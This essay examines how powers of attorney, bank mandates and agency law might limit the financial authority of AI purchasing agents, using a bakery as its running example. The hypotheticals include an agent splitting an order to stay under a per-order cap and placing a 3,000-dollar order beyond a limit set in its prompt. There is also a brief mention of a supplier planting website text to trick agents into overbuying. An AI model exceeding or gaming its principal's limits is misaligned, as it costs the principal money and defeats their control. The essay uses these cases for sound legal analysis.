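# Powers of attorney and bank mandates as models for limiting the financial authority of AI agents

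## The parties, the three instruments and the AI agents that spend money

Delegated financial authority is the power to spend, sign or pay with someone else's money. A daughter who pays her father's care home out of his account has it, and so does an office manager who orders paper on the company card. Lawyers, banks and payment companies have long had standard ways to grant, limit and end this authority. The main ones are the power of attorney, the signing rules that a company gives its bank, and the payment mandate, of which the direct debit is the best-known kind. AI companies and card networks now want to give the same sort of authority to AI agents, meaning software that uses an AI model to take actions such as ordering and paying for goods. The older instruments are an obvious place to look for limits, although their designers mostly had human delegates in mind.

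### Principal, delegate and third party

Any such arrangement has three parties. The principal is the person or company that grants the authority and whose money or legal position is at stake. The delegate acts for the principal. The third party is the bank, merchant or other person who deals with the delegate. In the care-home example, these are the father, the daughter and the home. When the daughter signs the home's contract in her father's name, and has the authority to do so, the contract binds him and the home but not her. This makes delegation useful but also risky, because the father now owes money under a signature he may never have seen.

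Delegation raises two questions. The first is what the daughter may do, which depends on what her father has permitted, expressly or by implication. Lawyers call this her actual authority. The second is when her acts bind him even though she exceeded that permission. Suppose he tells her to ask before committing him to more than 500 dollars a month, but tells the care home only that she handles his money. She then signs for a room at 700 dollars a month without asking. She has broken his instruction, but the home didn't know about it, and the law may hold him to the contract because he led the home reasonably to believe that she could sign. This is called apparent authority. A limit known only to the principal and the delegate may therefore not protect the principal against third parties.

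The word "agent" causes confusion because lawyers used it for centuries before software developers did. In law, an agent is a delegate who can bind the principal and owes the principal duties. An AI agent is software, and the name implies no legal status. The payments commentator David Birch notes in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026) that AI agents so far have no money, rights or liabilities, so each one spends from the account of a person or company. A merchant who receives an order must therefore find out which agent sent it, for whom it acts, and whether that person or company told it to place the order.

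### Three instruments

A power of attorney is a document in which a principal authorises someone to act for them in stated matters. A father might sign one that lets his daughter run his bank accounts, pay his bills and sell his car. She shows the document to the bank, and the bank deals with her. If he later develops dementia and loses mental capacity, an ordinary power of attorney would traditionally lapse just when he most needs it, so families use a durable power, which stays in force. The equivalent in England and Wales is a lasting power of attorney. In the United States each state has its own law, but in 2006 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for states to adopt, published a model called the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. Many states have enacted versions of it, so its text is a good guide to how American powers of attorney work.

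A company acts through people. Its directors decide who may commit it and up to what amount, then give the bank the rules it needs in a bank mandate, an instruction stating who may operate the account, up to what amount and with whose signatures. A plumbing firm might let its bookkeeper pay up to 1,000 dollars alone and either director pay up to 10,000, with both directors signing above that. The last rule is an example of joint authority, under which an act needs the approval of two or more people. *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), an article from the payments news service PYMNTS, reports that 57 percent of the chief financial officers in a survey said they required two approvals or a callback for outgoing payments. The bank mandate is separate from the firm's internal rules, so the two can differ, for example if the directors cut the bookkeeper's limit and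 forget to tell the bank.

A payment mandate is much narrower. It is a payer's advance consent to payments within stated terms. A household that pays for electricity by direct debit agrees once, and the electricity company then requests each month's payment from the household's bank. The terms may fix the amount, as with a gym membership, or let it vary with use, as with electricity. No separate delegate makes purchases for the payer. The company that receives the money also starts the payment, and it can collect only for itself, so a dishonest relative cannot use the mandate to buy something else.

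"Mandate" thus has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A bank mandate identifies who may operate an account and leaves them free to choose whom to pay. A payment mandate specifies the payee and the terms, so the payer does not have to trust anyone to choose where the money goes. The plumbing firm probably has both, a bank mandate naming its bookkeeper and directors and a direct debit for its van insurance. An AI agent could in principle work under either kind of limit, and what can go wrong depends heavily on which kind a product offers.

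### What AI agents can commit to

AI agents already spend money. Meta told investors in October 2026 that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases averaged more than 200 dollars, as Birch notes. Products differ in how far an agent may commit its user without asking.

OpenAI started cautiously with ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on 13 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. American Express, Mastercard and Visa helped to build it. At first, the wallet works through "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, and is available only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with an eligible US card, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases*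 (2026), a Reuters report.

*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once. When the agent has found something to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The approval leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the merchant nor the agent sees the real card.

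The agent has little authority under this arrangement. It searches, compares and fills the basket, but a person approves the specific goods and price before any money moves. The agent is like an office clerk who writes out a cheque for the director to sign, which gives the director a chance to catch the clerk's mistakes.

The arrangement that Visa and OpenAI announced five months earlier, on 10 June 2026, goes further. In its press release, Visa (2026) promised transactions within user permissions "such as spending limits, merchant categories or required approvals". A longer explanation from Visa (2026) on the same day adds approval thresholds, set by the consumer or the business, and tokens that work only for a specific agent and use. A spending limit stops a purchase that is too large, while an approval threshold sends large purchases to a human and lets small ones through. A merchant restriction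 controls where the money can go. Visa's two pages refer to merchant categories, whereas *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*, the Associated Press report by Ortutay and Sweet (2026), mentions approved merchants. The difference matters because a category such as "food wholesalers" may let in hundreds of sellers whom the user has never heard of.

In June much of this was still a plan. Visa's executive Jack Forestell gave the example of a customer who asks ChatGPT to find and buy wireless headphones for under 150 dollars. But The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* noted that the companies had announced no launch date, price or user interface, and Visa's own product page described the system as still in deployment. The companies did not yet know exactly how it would look to users, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*.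 OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout had failed. It charged merchants 4 percent of each sale, made errors and attracted few merchants, and OpenAI retired it in March. The product released in November asks the user to approve every purchase, and OpenAI expects to add standing limits later. The company foresees users who "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within spending limits, purchase categories or time periods, according to a statement quoted by Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*.

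Businesses can already let AI agents spend with corporate cards from the financial technology companies Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) describes agents using these cards to buy supplies, book travel and pay vendors without an employee entering payment details for each purchase. According to Mercury's help page *Agent cards*, only a human can create an agent card, and that person sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit that the agent cannot raise. This is close to a bank mandate with one signatory, except that the signatory is a program. According to *Giving agents the ability to pay*, by the payment company Stripe, users of Stripe's consumer wallet must still review each spending request, but the company plans to add spending limits and unreviewed purchases later.

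Third parties can also refuse an agent's transactions, and some do. JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents from shopping with credit cards that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

### From approving each purchase to a standing instruction

People may stop approving every purchase because it is inconvenient. Forestell expects most transactions to need a human's approval at first, but he described to the Associated Press a user who has done this a thousand times and whose agent then asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) that the safeguard should not last, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. In her view, payment systems rest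 on the assumption that a human decides to make each payment at the moment it is made, and this no longer holds once the human approves the instruction instead of each transaction.

A user who approves each purchase sees the basket and the price. With a standing instruction, she describes in advance purchases that nobody has seen yet, so she has to rely on its wording instead of checking each one herself. She discovers mistakes from the statement or the delivery, after the money has gone. The merchant also has weaker evidence of her consent, such as a general approval given in March for "office supplies up to 300 dollars" to support an order placed in August. The authority no longer ends with a single purchase, and may continue until the instruction's end date or until somebody remembers to cancel it.

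In Wagman's example, an agent has a budget of 5,000 dollars to book a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that excludes checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge," she writes, and payment systems can verify only the authorization to spend.

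The contrast with per-purchase approval is perhaps less sharp than she makes it. An approval screen would probably show the date of the flight but might well omit the distance to the beach, and a user on the thousandth approval may have stopped reading. The daughter with a power of attorney and the bookkeeper on the bank mandate already work under standing instructions, and they too can stay within the amount and still choose badly.

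### The bakery

Suppose the owner of a small bakery lets an AI agent order supplies and pay the bills. The agent may spend up to 800 dollars an order and 5,000 dollars a month, and may buy from three suppliers: a flour mill, a dairy wholesaler and a packaging firm. The owner sets this up once and does not approve individual orders. She has told the suppliers that the agent will order for the bakery, but not what its limits are. The bakery is the principal and the agent is the delegate. The suppliers and the bakery's bank are third parties.

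Products for such a customer exist. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s New AI Agent Purchases Business Supplies* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI company Anthropic unveiled an app in which its model Claude acts for professionals and small business owners, with tasks that include buying supplies. Mastercard has used similar examples for its own agent payments. In the Associated Press report, a coffee shop lets an agent buy advertising, and on a Mastercard page, an entrepreneur opening a flower shop has an agent buy a domain name and a hosting service.

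Six orders at the full 800 dollars come to 4,800 dollars, and a seventh would exceed the monthly limit. A card that carries both limits can enforce them from the payment amounts alone. The supplier list is harder to enforce. The agent might find the same flour for 600 dollars from a fourth seller, less than the mill charges. The order would be within both limits and save money, but the agent would have no authority to place it. PYMNTS gives nearly the same case, in which a company approves a renewal with a named supplier and a cheaper quote from a different seller falls outside the approval. A card with only a spending limit would allow the flour payment, and so would a card restricted to food wholesalers as a category. Only a control that names the three suppliers would stop it.

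Other orders pass every one of these checks. The bakery needs $1,500 of flour, and the agent places two $750 orders with the mill on the same afternoon. Or it spends $780 on cake boxes, enough for two years, because the packaging firm offered a discount. The owner would object to the boxes and perhaps to the split flour order.

Card controls also apply only at the time of payment, and the bakery can owe money before then. If the agent emails the mill an order for 2,000 dollars of flour, payable in 30 days, there is no card transaction for the 800-dollar limit to block. When the payment is due a month later, the limit blocks it, as the owner intended. But the mill, which didn't know about the limit, has already delivered the flour and expects to be paid.

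## Actual and apparent authority, and whether software can hold either

If a bakery's AI agent orders more from a mill than the owner permitted, she will object to paying because she never permitted an order of that size. Courts have heard this defence about human delegates for centuries, and it often fails because apparent authority can bind a principal to more than she permitted. An AI agent makes the question harder, since the rules on authority assume that the delegate is a person.

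### What the principal permitted and what the third party may believe

The standard American definitions come from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of case law that courts often follow although it is not a statute. A delegate has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to him, that she wants him to act as he does. The authority is express if she put it into words, and implied if she didn't but he reasonably understands the act to be part of the task.

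*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a delegate who must send a document by overnight mail. His principal has not named a courier, so he may choose one. If she sets a $100 limit and wants the document delivered by 10 a.m., he may pay UPS $95 even though the Postal Service charges $75, provided he has a sensible reason, such as recent trouble with the mail. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and owes her the extra $50.

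Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the delegate has authority and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Actual authority also requires a reasonable belief traceable to the principal, but, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains, it depends on the delegate's belief rather than the third party's. The daughter in the care-home example could therefore bind her father even though she knew she was breaking his instruction.

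The leading English case on apparent authority is *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties*, from 1964. A director named Kapoor ran a property company as if he were its managing director, although the board had never appointed him to that post. He hired a firm of architects, and the company later refused to pay them. The Court of Appeal made it pay because the other directors had known what Kapoor was doing and let him do it. Lord Justice Diplock explained that when a company lets someone act in its business, it represents to anyone who sees him doing so that he has the authority such a person usually has. To enforce the contract, the architects had to show that someone with actual authority to manage the company had represented that Kapoor could make such contracts, and that they had relied on that. The company's constitution also must not have prevented it from entering into the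 contract or delegating the authority to make it.

A secret limit on an agent's authority does little to defeat a belief formed in this way. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, Deborah DeMott describes a 1917 American case, *Kidd v Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* Edison's company hired singers for "tone test" recitals, where audiences could compare a live voice with a recording. The company had told its delegate to promise payment only out of each recital's takings. He instead promised the singers unconditional fees, as was normal for recitals, and the court held the company to his promise. Although these recitals were new, the singers had no reason to suspect a restriction unheard of in their trade. If a bakery used an AI purchasing agent, for which no custom yet exists, a court could similarly look at how bakeries ordinarily buy flour.

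The rule places the loss on the party who could most easily have prevented it. Edison's company could easily have told the singers about the limit, but they had no way to discover it themselves. DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, gives a second justification, which is that some principals authorise a deal and deny it only once they regret it, and the third party cannot prove what the principal privately told the delegate. An instruction in an AI agent's prompt raises the same problem. The owner could show the mill a prompt containing an 800-dollar limit, but the mill could not easily tell when she had written it.

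A third party's belief in an agent's authority must come from the principal's words or conduct, so an agent cannot create apparent authority by vouching for himself. Lord Keith held in *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas SA ('The Ocean Frost')*, a 1986 House of Lords case, that the purported agent's acts are irrelevant as evidence against the principal. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for American juries, contains the same rule. An AI agent's email claiming that it may spend up to 5,000 dollars would therefore not create apparent authority on which the mill could rely.

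The belief must also be reasonable. In *CSX Transportation v Recovery Express*, which DeMott also discusses, a railway company sold scrap railcars to a man who wrote from a Recovery Express email address. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and CSX sued Recovery Express. Recovery Express had given him the address, but the court held that an email address shows only some association with a business. Otherwise, it reasoned, any employee with a company address, even a night watchman, could sign the same contracts as the president. DeMott sees "a careless principal and a credulous third party, linked by a devious agent" as a recurring pattern in these disputes.

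### Rules that spare third parties the checking

Someone who deals with a large company cannot attend its board meetings to check whether the directors followed their own procedures. English courts addressed this problem in *Royal British Bank v Turquand* in 1856. The company's constitution let its directors borrow money if the shareholders had passed a resolution. The bank lent the company money, and the company later argued that no proper resolution existed. The court held that the bank could assume the company had followed its internal procedures. Lawyers call this the Turquand rule, or the indoor management rule.

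The rule does not protect a third party who has good reason to be suspicious but asks no questions. In the Privy Council case *East Asia Company Ltd v PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo* (2019), a director signed a share sale agreement on his company's behalf. The judges found that he had no apparent authority to do so, partly because the other side had not relied on any representation by the company, as Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2019) reports. They also had to decide how far the law protects a third party who has been "put on enquiry", meaning one who has seen something that should have prompted questions. Todd and Gillyon, in *Ostensible or Apparent Authority and the Indoor Management Principle*, treat being put on enquiry as the limit on the protection for innocent outsiders.

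Section 40 of the UK Companies Act 2006 goes further than Turquand. If an outsider deals with a company in good faith, the law treats the directors' power to bind it, or to authorise others to do so, as free of any limitation in the company's constitution. The outsider need not look for such limits, and knowing that the directors are exceeding them is not in itself bad faith. But the section concerns limits on the directors' powers under the constitution, so it does not remove the 1,000-dollar cap that the directors of a plumbing firm have placed on their bookkeeper. A supplier who dealt with the bookkeeper above that cap would have to rely on apparent authority.

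Banks were often unwilling to honour powers of attorney, fearing that the document was forged or that the delegate was stealing. The official comments to the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model act by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), cite a survey of American lawyers from before the act was drafted. In that survey, 63 percent reported occasional difficulty getting third parties to accept a power of attorney, and another 17 percent reported frequent difficulty.

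The Act responds by protecting those who accept a power of attorney and penalizing those who refuse one without good reason. Section 119 applies to a power of attorney that appears to have been verified before a notary or similar official. A bank that accepts one in good faith may treat it as genuine, valid and still in force, and may assume the delegate is acting within it, unless the bank actually knows otherwise. Good faith here means only honesty, so a careless but honest bank is still protected. Under apparent authority, by contrast, a third party's belief must be reasonable as well as sincere. If a bank acts through employees, only the knowledge of the employee handling the transaction counts, so the bank may be protected even if the principal's son had warned another branch.

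Under section 120, the bank has seven business days to accept the document or ask for a translation, a lawyer's opinion or the delegate's certification of the facts under penalty of perjury. Once it receives what it asked for, it has five business days to accept. It cannot insist on its own form. It may refuse if it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or does not cover the request, or if it has reported suspected abuse of the principal to adult protective services or knows that someone else has. A court can order a bank that refuses without a permitted ground to accept the document and pay the legal costs. States can choose a narrower version of section 120 that penalises banks only for refusing the standard statutory form.

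The Act's drafters describe all this as an exchange in which third parties must accept the delegate's authority but need not investigate him or what he does. Protection against theft has to come from elsewhere. Some dangerous powers, such as the power to make gifts, must be granted expressly. The delegate owes duties to the principal and must make good what he takes, and relatives, carers and public agencies can ask a court to review his conduct. Linda Whitton, the Act's reporter, observes in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* (2007) that power-of-attorney statutes generally leave monitoring to the principal, and that a power of attorney "is only as protective as the agent is trustworthy".

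The Act defines an agent as a person, so the bakery's owner cannot name an AI agent in a power of attorney, and section 120 does not oblige any supplier to deal with one. A legislature could change the definition, but the change would protect suppliers while the principal lost much of their own protection. A court can order a dishonest daughter to repay her father, but the same order against a program would recover nothing, so the legislature would also have to decide which person should pay instead.

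### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, DeMott argues that AI agents are tools. Eliza Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) sets out DeMott's argument and largely agrees with it. DeMott calls the AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and holds that it is the legal agent of neither, even though it can work unsupervised. The argument rests on four requirements of agency, which are not equally strong.

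Agency is a relationship between two persons. In law, a person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe obligations. This includes human beings, companies and governments, but not AI agents. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, therefore writes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The requirement that both parties be persons is the strongest of the four, because it appears in the Restatement's definition and leaves a court little room for interpretation.

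The delegate must also consent. A bookkeeper becomes the firm's agent only when she agrees to act for it and under its control. She can turn down the job or resign, whereas software runs when someone starts it. Courts usually judge consent by outward signs, but those signs matter because they come from someone who can take on an obligation. Current AI models can write "I agree" and do refuse some tasks, but by this reasoning that counts as consent only if a model can take on an obligation. The consent requirement therefore seems to depend on personhood, and adds little as a separate test.

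A legal agent is a fiduciary and must put the principal's interests ahead of his own. A developer can train a model to behave in a way that looks loyal, but that training does not create a duty that somebody can enforce in court. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on Inyoung Cheong's website, points out that the companies that train and host a model also impose rules on it, and that these rules can override the user's instructions.

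Finally, Mik reports DeMott's point that a legal agent must have assets of its own because it is liable for losses it causes to the principal or to third parties. Taken literally, this would exclude people who can be agents. A bankrupt bookkeeper can still bind her employer, and DeMott herself noted in the earlier article that a child may act as an agent and bind an adult to a contract that would not bind the child. Under the Restatement, almost any person can act for another, and the delegate's own liability is a separate matter. A delegate's assets make its duties worth something to the principal, but a person can be an agent without them.

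The case thus rests mostly on personhood, which a legislature can grant. Companies have it without having minds. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that granting it to AI agents would be neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, she writes, nonhuman legal persons such as companies, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such human behind it. If the bakery's agent became a legal person, the mill could sue it, but the agent might have no money or no officer who could answer questions.

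Treating the software as a legal agent would also expose the bakery to the rule that a principal is generally taken to know whatever her agent knows that is material to his work. DeMott warns that under this rule a business could be taken to know everything its AI agent had processed. If the mill sent the agent a forty-page document changing its returns policy, the owner might be treated as having read it. DeMott sees some benefit for litigants, who could more easily prove what a company knew. Mik is doubtful, because the rule was made for knowledge in human brains, and nobody can readily extract what is stored in the weights of a neural network.

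### Apparent authority for something that is not an agent

DeMott suggests that one part of agency law, apparent authority, could still supply "anchor points for liability" when a business presents a tool to others as if it could act for the business. A customer cannot see the tool's instructions or tell whether it is working properly, so on this view it would be unfair to let the business escape liability by proving that the software did not do what its programmers wanted.

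Mik raises two objections. The first is that if the AI agent is a tool, its user is responsible for it anyway, so apparent authority is redundant. The second is that apparent authority requires the third party to believe that one entity is acting with another's permission, and this belief may be missing. A shopper who uses an AI assistant on Amazon's website probably thinks that she is dealing with Amazon, and forms no belief about whether Amazon has authorised its assistant. The necessary belief is even harder to find if the software works unseen in the background, or if the other side is also an AI agent.

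Mik finds support in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, so it refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to compensate the customer for negligent misrepresentation. It did not need to ask whether the chatbot had authority. But the case concerned misleading information, and it did not decide whether software can commit a company to a purchase that nobody there wanted.

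How the user introduces the software may matter more than either writer's general position. The bakery's owner told her suppliers that an AI agent would place orders for her, so the mill knows that something is acting for the bakery. Judges developed apparent authority for a situation fairly close to this one. If the same software sends emails in the owner's name, the mill knows only about the owner. The Restatement has a rule for the reverse case, in which the third party does not know that a principal exists. The hidden principal may not rely on private instructions that reduce the delegate's authority below what the third party would reasonably expect if he knew about her. It would be odd if a principal who hid the software had a better defence than one who hid her own existence.

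### Agency law as a source of warnings

Other scholars use agency law without claiming that AI agents are legal agents. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) draws on agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what is likely to go wrong. The delegate knows things the principal does not, has discretion the principal cannot fully specify, and may serve someone else's interests. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are off limits and when the agent should come back for consent. Kolt also discusses the limits of the comparison. Principals usually control human delegates through incentives, monitoring and legal enforcement, but he doubts that these will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

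Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a specification of harms that engineers should prevent, but they reject applying it directly to software. A human delegate may stay within a 100-dollar limit because he would have to repay any excess, whereas a program faces no such liability. They look instead to application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which one program sends requests to another. A supplier's API could, for example, reject any bakery order above 800 dollars that lacked a code from the owner. The limit would then hold whether or not the AI agent understood it.

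*Agents Aren't Agents* focuses more on how the comparison can mislead users. Someone who hears the word "agent" may assume that the software owes her loyalty and that somebody will be held responsible for its mistakes, but the provider's terms of service may cap the provider's liability and send disputes to arbitration. The paper imagines a literary agency, LitAI, whose software pitches a new author's book to publishers. If the author has a legal agent, it is the company, not the software. The software cannot be the company's subagent either, because a subagent must be liable to the author and must put her interests ahead of LitAI's. The paper argues that the only plausible arrangement is for LitAI to be the agent and take full responsibility for what its software does.

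That conclusion suits a company that undertakes to represent someone. It fits the bakery less well, since a firm that supplies general-purpose software has not obviously agreed to act as the bakery's purchasing manager. Christina Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025), also thinks present agency law is inadequate for AI agents, but would adapt it instead of abandoning the comparison. These writers disagree about how useful agency law is as a model, but none of their arguments requires the bakery's software to be a legal agent. Their work is therefore largely compatible with DeMott's position, though she would warn them against borrowing agency law's vocabulary without the doctrine that gives it meaning.

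### How software binds the person who uses it

Companies were contracting by computer long before anyone used a language model for it, and legislators gave them rules that do not depend on agency. The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), another model law from the Uniform Law Commission, which every state except New York has enacted. It uses the unfortunate term "electronic agent" for a program that initiates or responds to transactions without a human reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a human.

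Section 14 rules out the defence that no one at the bakery had looked at the order, but it does not settle what happens when the program exceeds its user's instructions. The official commentary suggests an answer by describing an electronic agent as a machine and the tool of the person who uses it. DeMott drew the same conclusion from general agency law in her earlier article. She compared such a program to a typewriter or a fax machine, and argued that a malfunction has the same consequences for the user even if neither the user nor the designer could have foreseen it. On her account, the user of a program cannot escape liability as an employer sometimes can, by showing that an employee had gone off on business of his own.

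The newest international text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, is more explicit. The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted it in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 5, a court may not deny a contract validity solely because no natural person reviewed the automated steps. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing automated messages. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The guide calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality" and suggests identifying the user by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

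Attribution settles only whose action it was. Its legal consequences depend on other rules. Under Article 8, which countries may adopt or leave out, the other party may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it. According to the guide, an action is unexpected if the user would have refused the contract, or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms, had she known of the action from the outset. Article 8 covers programming errors and interference by outsiders as well as the unpredictable output of AI systems.

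Some drafters thought article 8 unnecessary or even harmful, since contract law already has doctrines of mistake. The drafters also considered a rule for establishing what a party knows when a machine conducts its business. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party had put it into operation. In the end they left the matter to judges.

### The bakery's 3,000-dollar order

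Now suppose the bakery's 800-dollar limit appears only in the AI agent's prompt. No card or ordering system enforces it, and the mill does not know about it. The agent emails the mill an order for 3,000 dollars of flour on 30 days' credit, and the mill accepts and delivers.

The bakery would probably have to pay whether a court used the tool theory or apparent authority. On the tool theory, the order is the bakery's own, as if the owner had sent it herself, and article 7 of the Model Law would attribute it to her. Her private instruction is evidence of what she wanted, but the mill received an ordinary order and accepted it. Under apparent authority, the mill would have relied on her representation to suppliers that an AI agent would order for the bakery. The mill would not have known about the 800-dollar limit, just as the singers did not know about Edison's payment terms. American courts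 have not settled which framework applies to AI agents, as Frankfurt Kurnit's law firm commentary *Agentic AI Part II* notes.

The owner might not be bound if the order is so large that the mill should have questioned it. If the bakery usually buys 700 dollars of flour at a time, an order for 3,000 is unusual but easy to explain, perhaps by a wedding season or an expected price rise. If the order is for more flour than the mill's driver knows the shop can hold, the mill should probably telephone before delivering. For apparent authority, the mill's belief that the agent had permission would no longer be reasonable. Under article 8, the mill ought to have known that the owner did not expect the order, but she would also have to show that she could not reasonably have expected it. That may be difficult if she put her only spending limit in a prompt, knowing that AI models sometimes fail to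 follow instructions. If the mill had planted text on its website to trick AI agents into ordering more, its knowledge of the trick would defeat its claim to have relied on the order innocently.

The theories can give different results when the owner has told the suppliers nothing and the first order arrives from the bakery's email address. If a human employee with no purchasing role had sent it, *CSX* suggests that the bakery could refuse to pay, because an email address alone does not confer apparent authority. If the owner's AI agent sent it, the tool theory treats the order as hers because she set the software to work on ordering. She may therefore be more exposed to liability for the agent's order than for the employee's.

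She also has less chance of recovering the money. A human buyer who knew of the 800-dollar limit and ordered 3,000 dollars' worth would have broken his duty to stay within his authority, and she could claim her loss from him. The AI agent owes her no duty, and any claim against its provider depends on other law and on her contract with it. She would do best to act as soon as she sees the order confirmation, because the mill may agree to cancel before it has loaded the lorry. If she knows the mill is relying on a mistaken order and says nothing, her silence can itself make her liable under the Restatement.

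Telling the mill about the limit beforehand would have protected the owner much better than putting it in the prompt. If she had written that the agent could order only up to 800 dollars at a time, the mill could not reasonably have believed that the agent had authority for 3,000. Article 7 also allows the two businesses to agree that a larger order counts as the bakery's only after the owner confirms it herself. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard wording for business contracts of this sort, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL, though the institute had not approved their May 2026 version.

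## How a power of attorney defines what the delegate may do

The limits in a power of attorney are written in the document that the delegate shows to the bank or the buyer, unlike the 800-dollar limit in the bakery's prompt. A father who gives his daughter a power of attorney cannot foresee every transfer, form and letter that she will have to deal with over ten years. But if he writes only that she "may manage my money", a bank clerk cannot tell whether that includes closing an account or taking out a loan.

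### Subjects with ready-made definitions

NCCUSL's Uniform Power of Attorney Act moves most of the drafting from the document into the statute. The Act's optional form lists thirteen subjects, such as real property, taxes, and "Banks and Other Financial Institutions", and the principal initials each one he wants to delegate. A separate section of the Act sets out what the delegate may do under each subject. Under section 202, naming a subject incorporates its section by reference, which has the same effect as copying the whole section into the document. Someone who drafts a power of attorney from scratch can do the same by using the subject's name or citing the section number. About 30 states had a similar process by October 2023, according to the Michigan Legislature's *House Bills 4644 through 4646 (as passed by the House)* (2023).

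The father gives his daughter all the powers in Section 208 by initialling one line, for banking. She may open, change and close accounts at any bank she selects, withdraw money, receive statements, rent a safe deposit box, and apply for and use credit and debit cards. She may also borrow money in his name and pledge his belongings as security, which he might not expect if he initialled the line so that she could pay the gas bill.

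Section 203 then attaches general powers to every subject the father has initialled. The daughter may make contracts with anyone on terms she finds agreeable, hire a lawyer or an accountant, settle claims and read messages meant for her father. The section ends with a power to "do any lawful act with respect to the subject", so she may do nearly anything within that subject that he has not forbidden. To grant less, he has to say so in the form's space for special instructions, for example by ruling out loans or naming a single bank.

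### Acts that need express words

Section 201(a) reverses that rule for a short list of acts. The delegate may do these only if the document expressly says so:

- make a gift
- create, change or end a trust during the principal's lifetime
- create or change rights of survivorship, which pass a jointly owned asset to the surviving owner
- create or change a beneficiary designation, for example on a life insurance policy
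- pass her authority on to someone else
- waive the principal's right to a survivor's pension
- use powers that the principal holds as a fiduciary for other people
- refuse property left to the principal (each state decides whether to include this one)

The form lists certain acts on separate lines under a printed warning, with no option to grant them all at once. A father who initials "All Preceding Subjects", or writes that his daughter may do everything he could do himself, has not authorised any of these acts. According to the official comment, listing them separately reduces the risk that a principal will authorise one by accident.

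NCCUSL justifies the list by the risk these acts pose to the principal's property and to his plans for who inherits it. Most of them give away his property or change who will receive it when he dies, and he gets nothing in return. When the daughter sells his car, the price goes into his account, and anyone can compare it with what the car was worth. When she makes herself the beneficiary of his life insurance, no money moves during his lifetime and he may never find out. Under the 1988 model law that the Act replaced, general authority over insurance included the power to name a policy's beneficiary. Passing authority on carries a different risk, because it puts someone the principal did not choose in charge of his money.

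The list sorts acts by kind, regardless of size. It does not include selling the family home or borrowing, although a bad sale can cost the principal far more than the gift of a watch. The principal has to rely on the delegate's duties to him for protection against a bad sale. The Act also restricts delegates who are not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant. Unless the document says otherwise, they may not use their authority to give themselves or their dependants an interest in his property, even if they have express power to make gifts.

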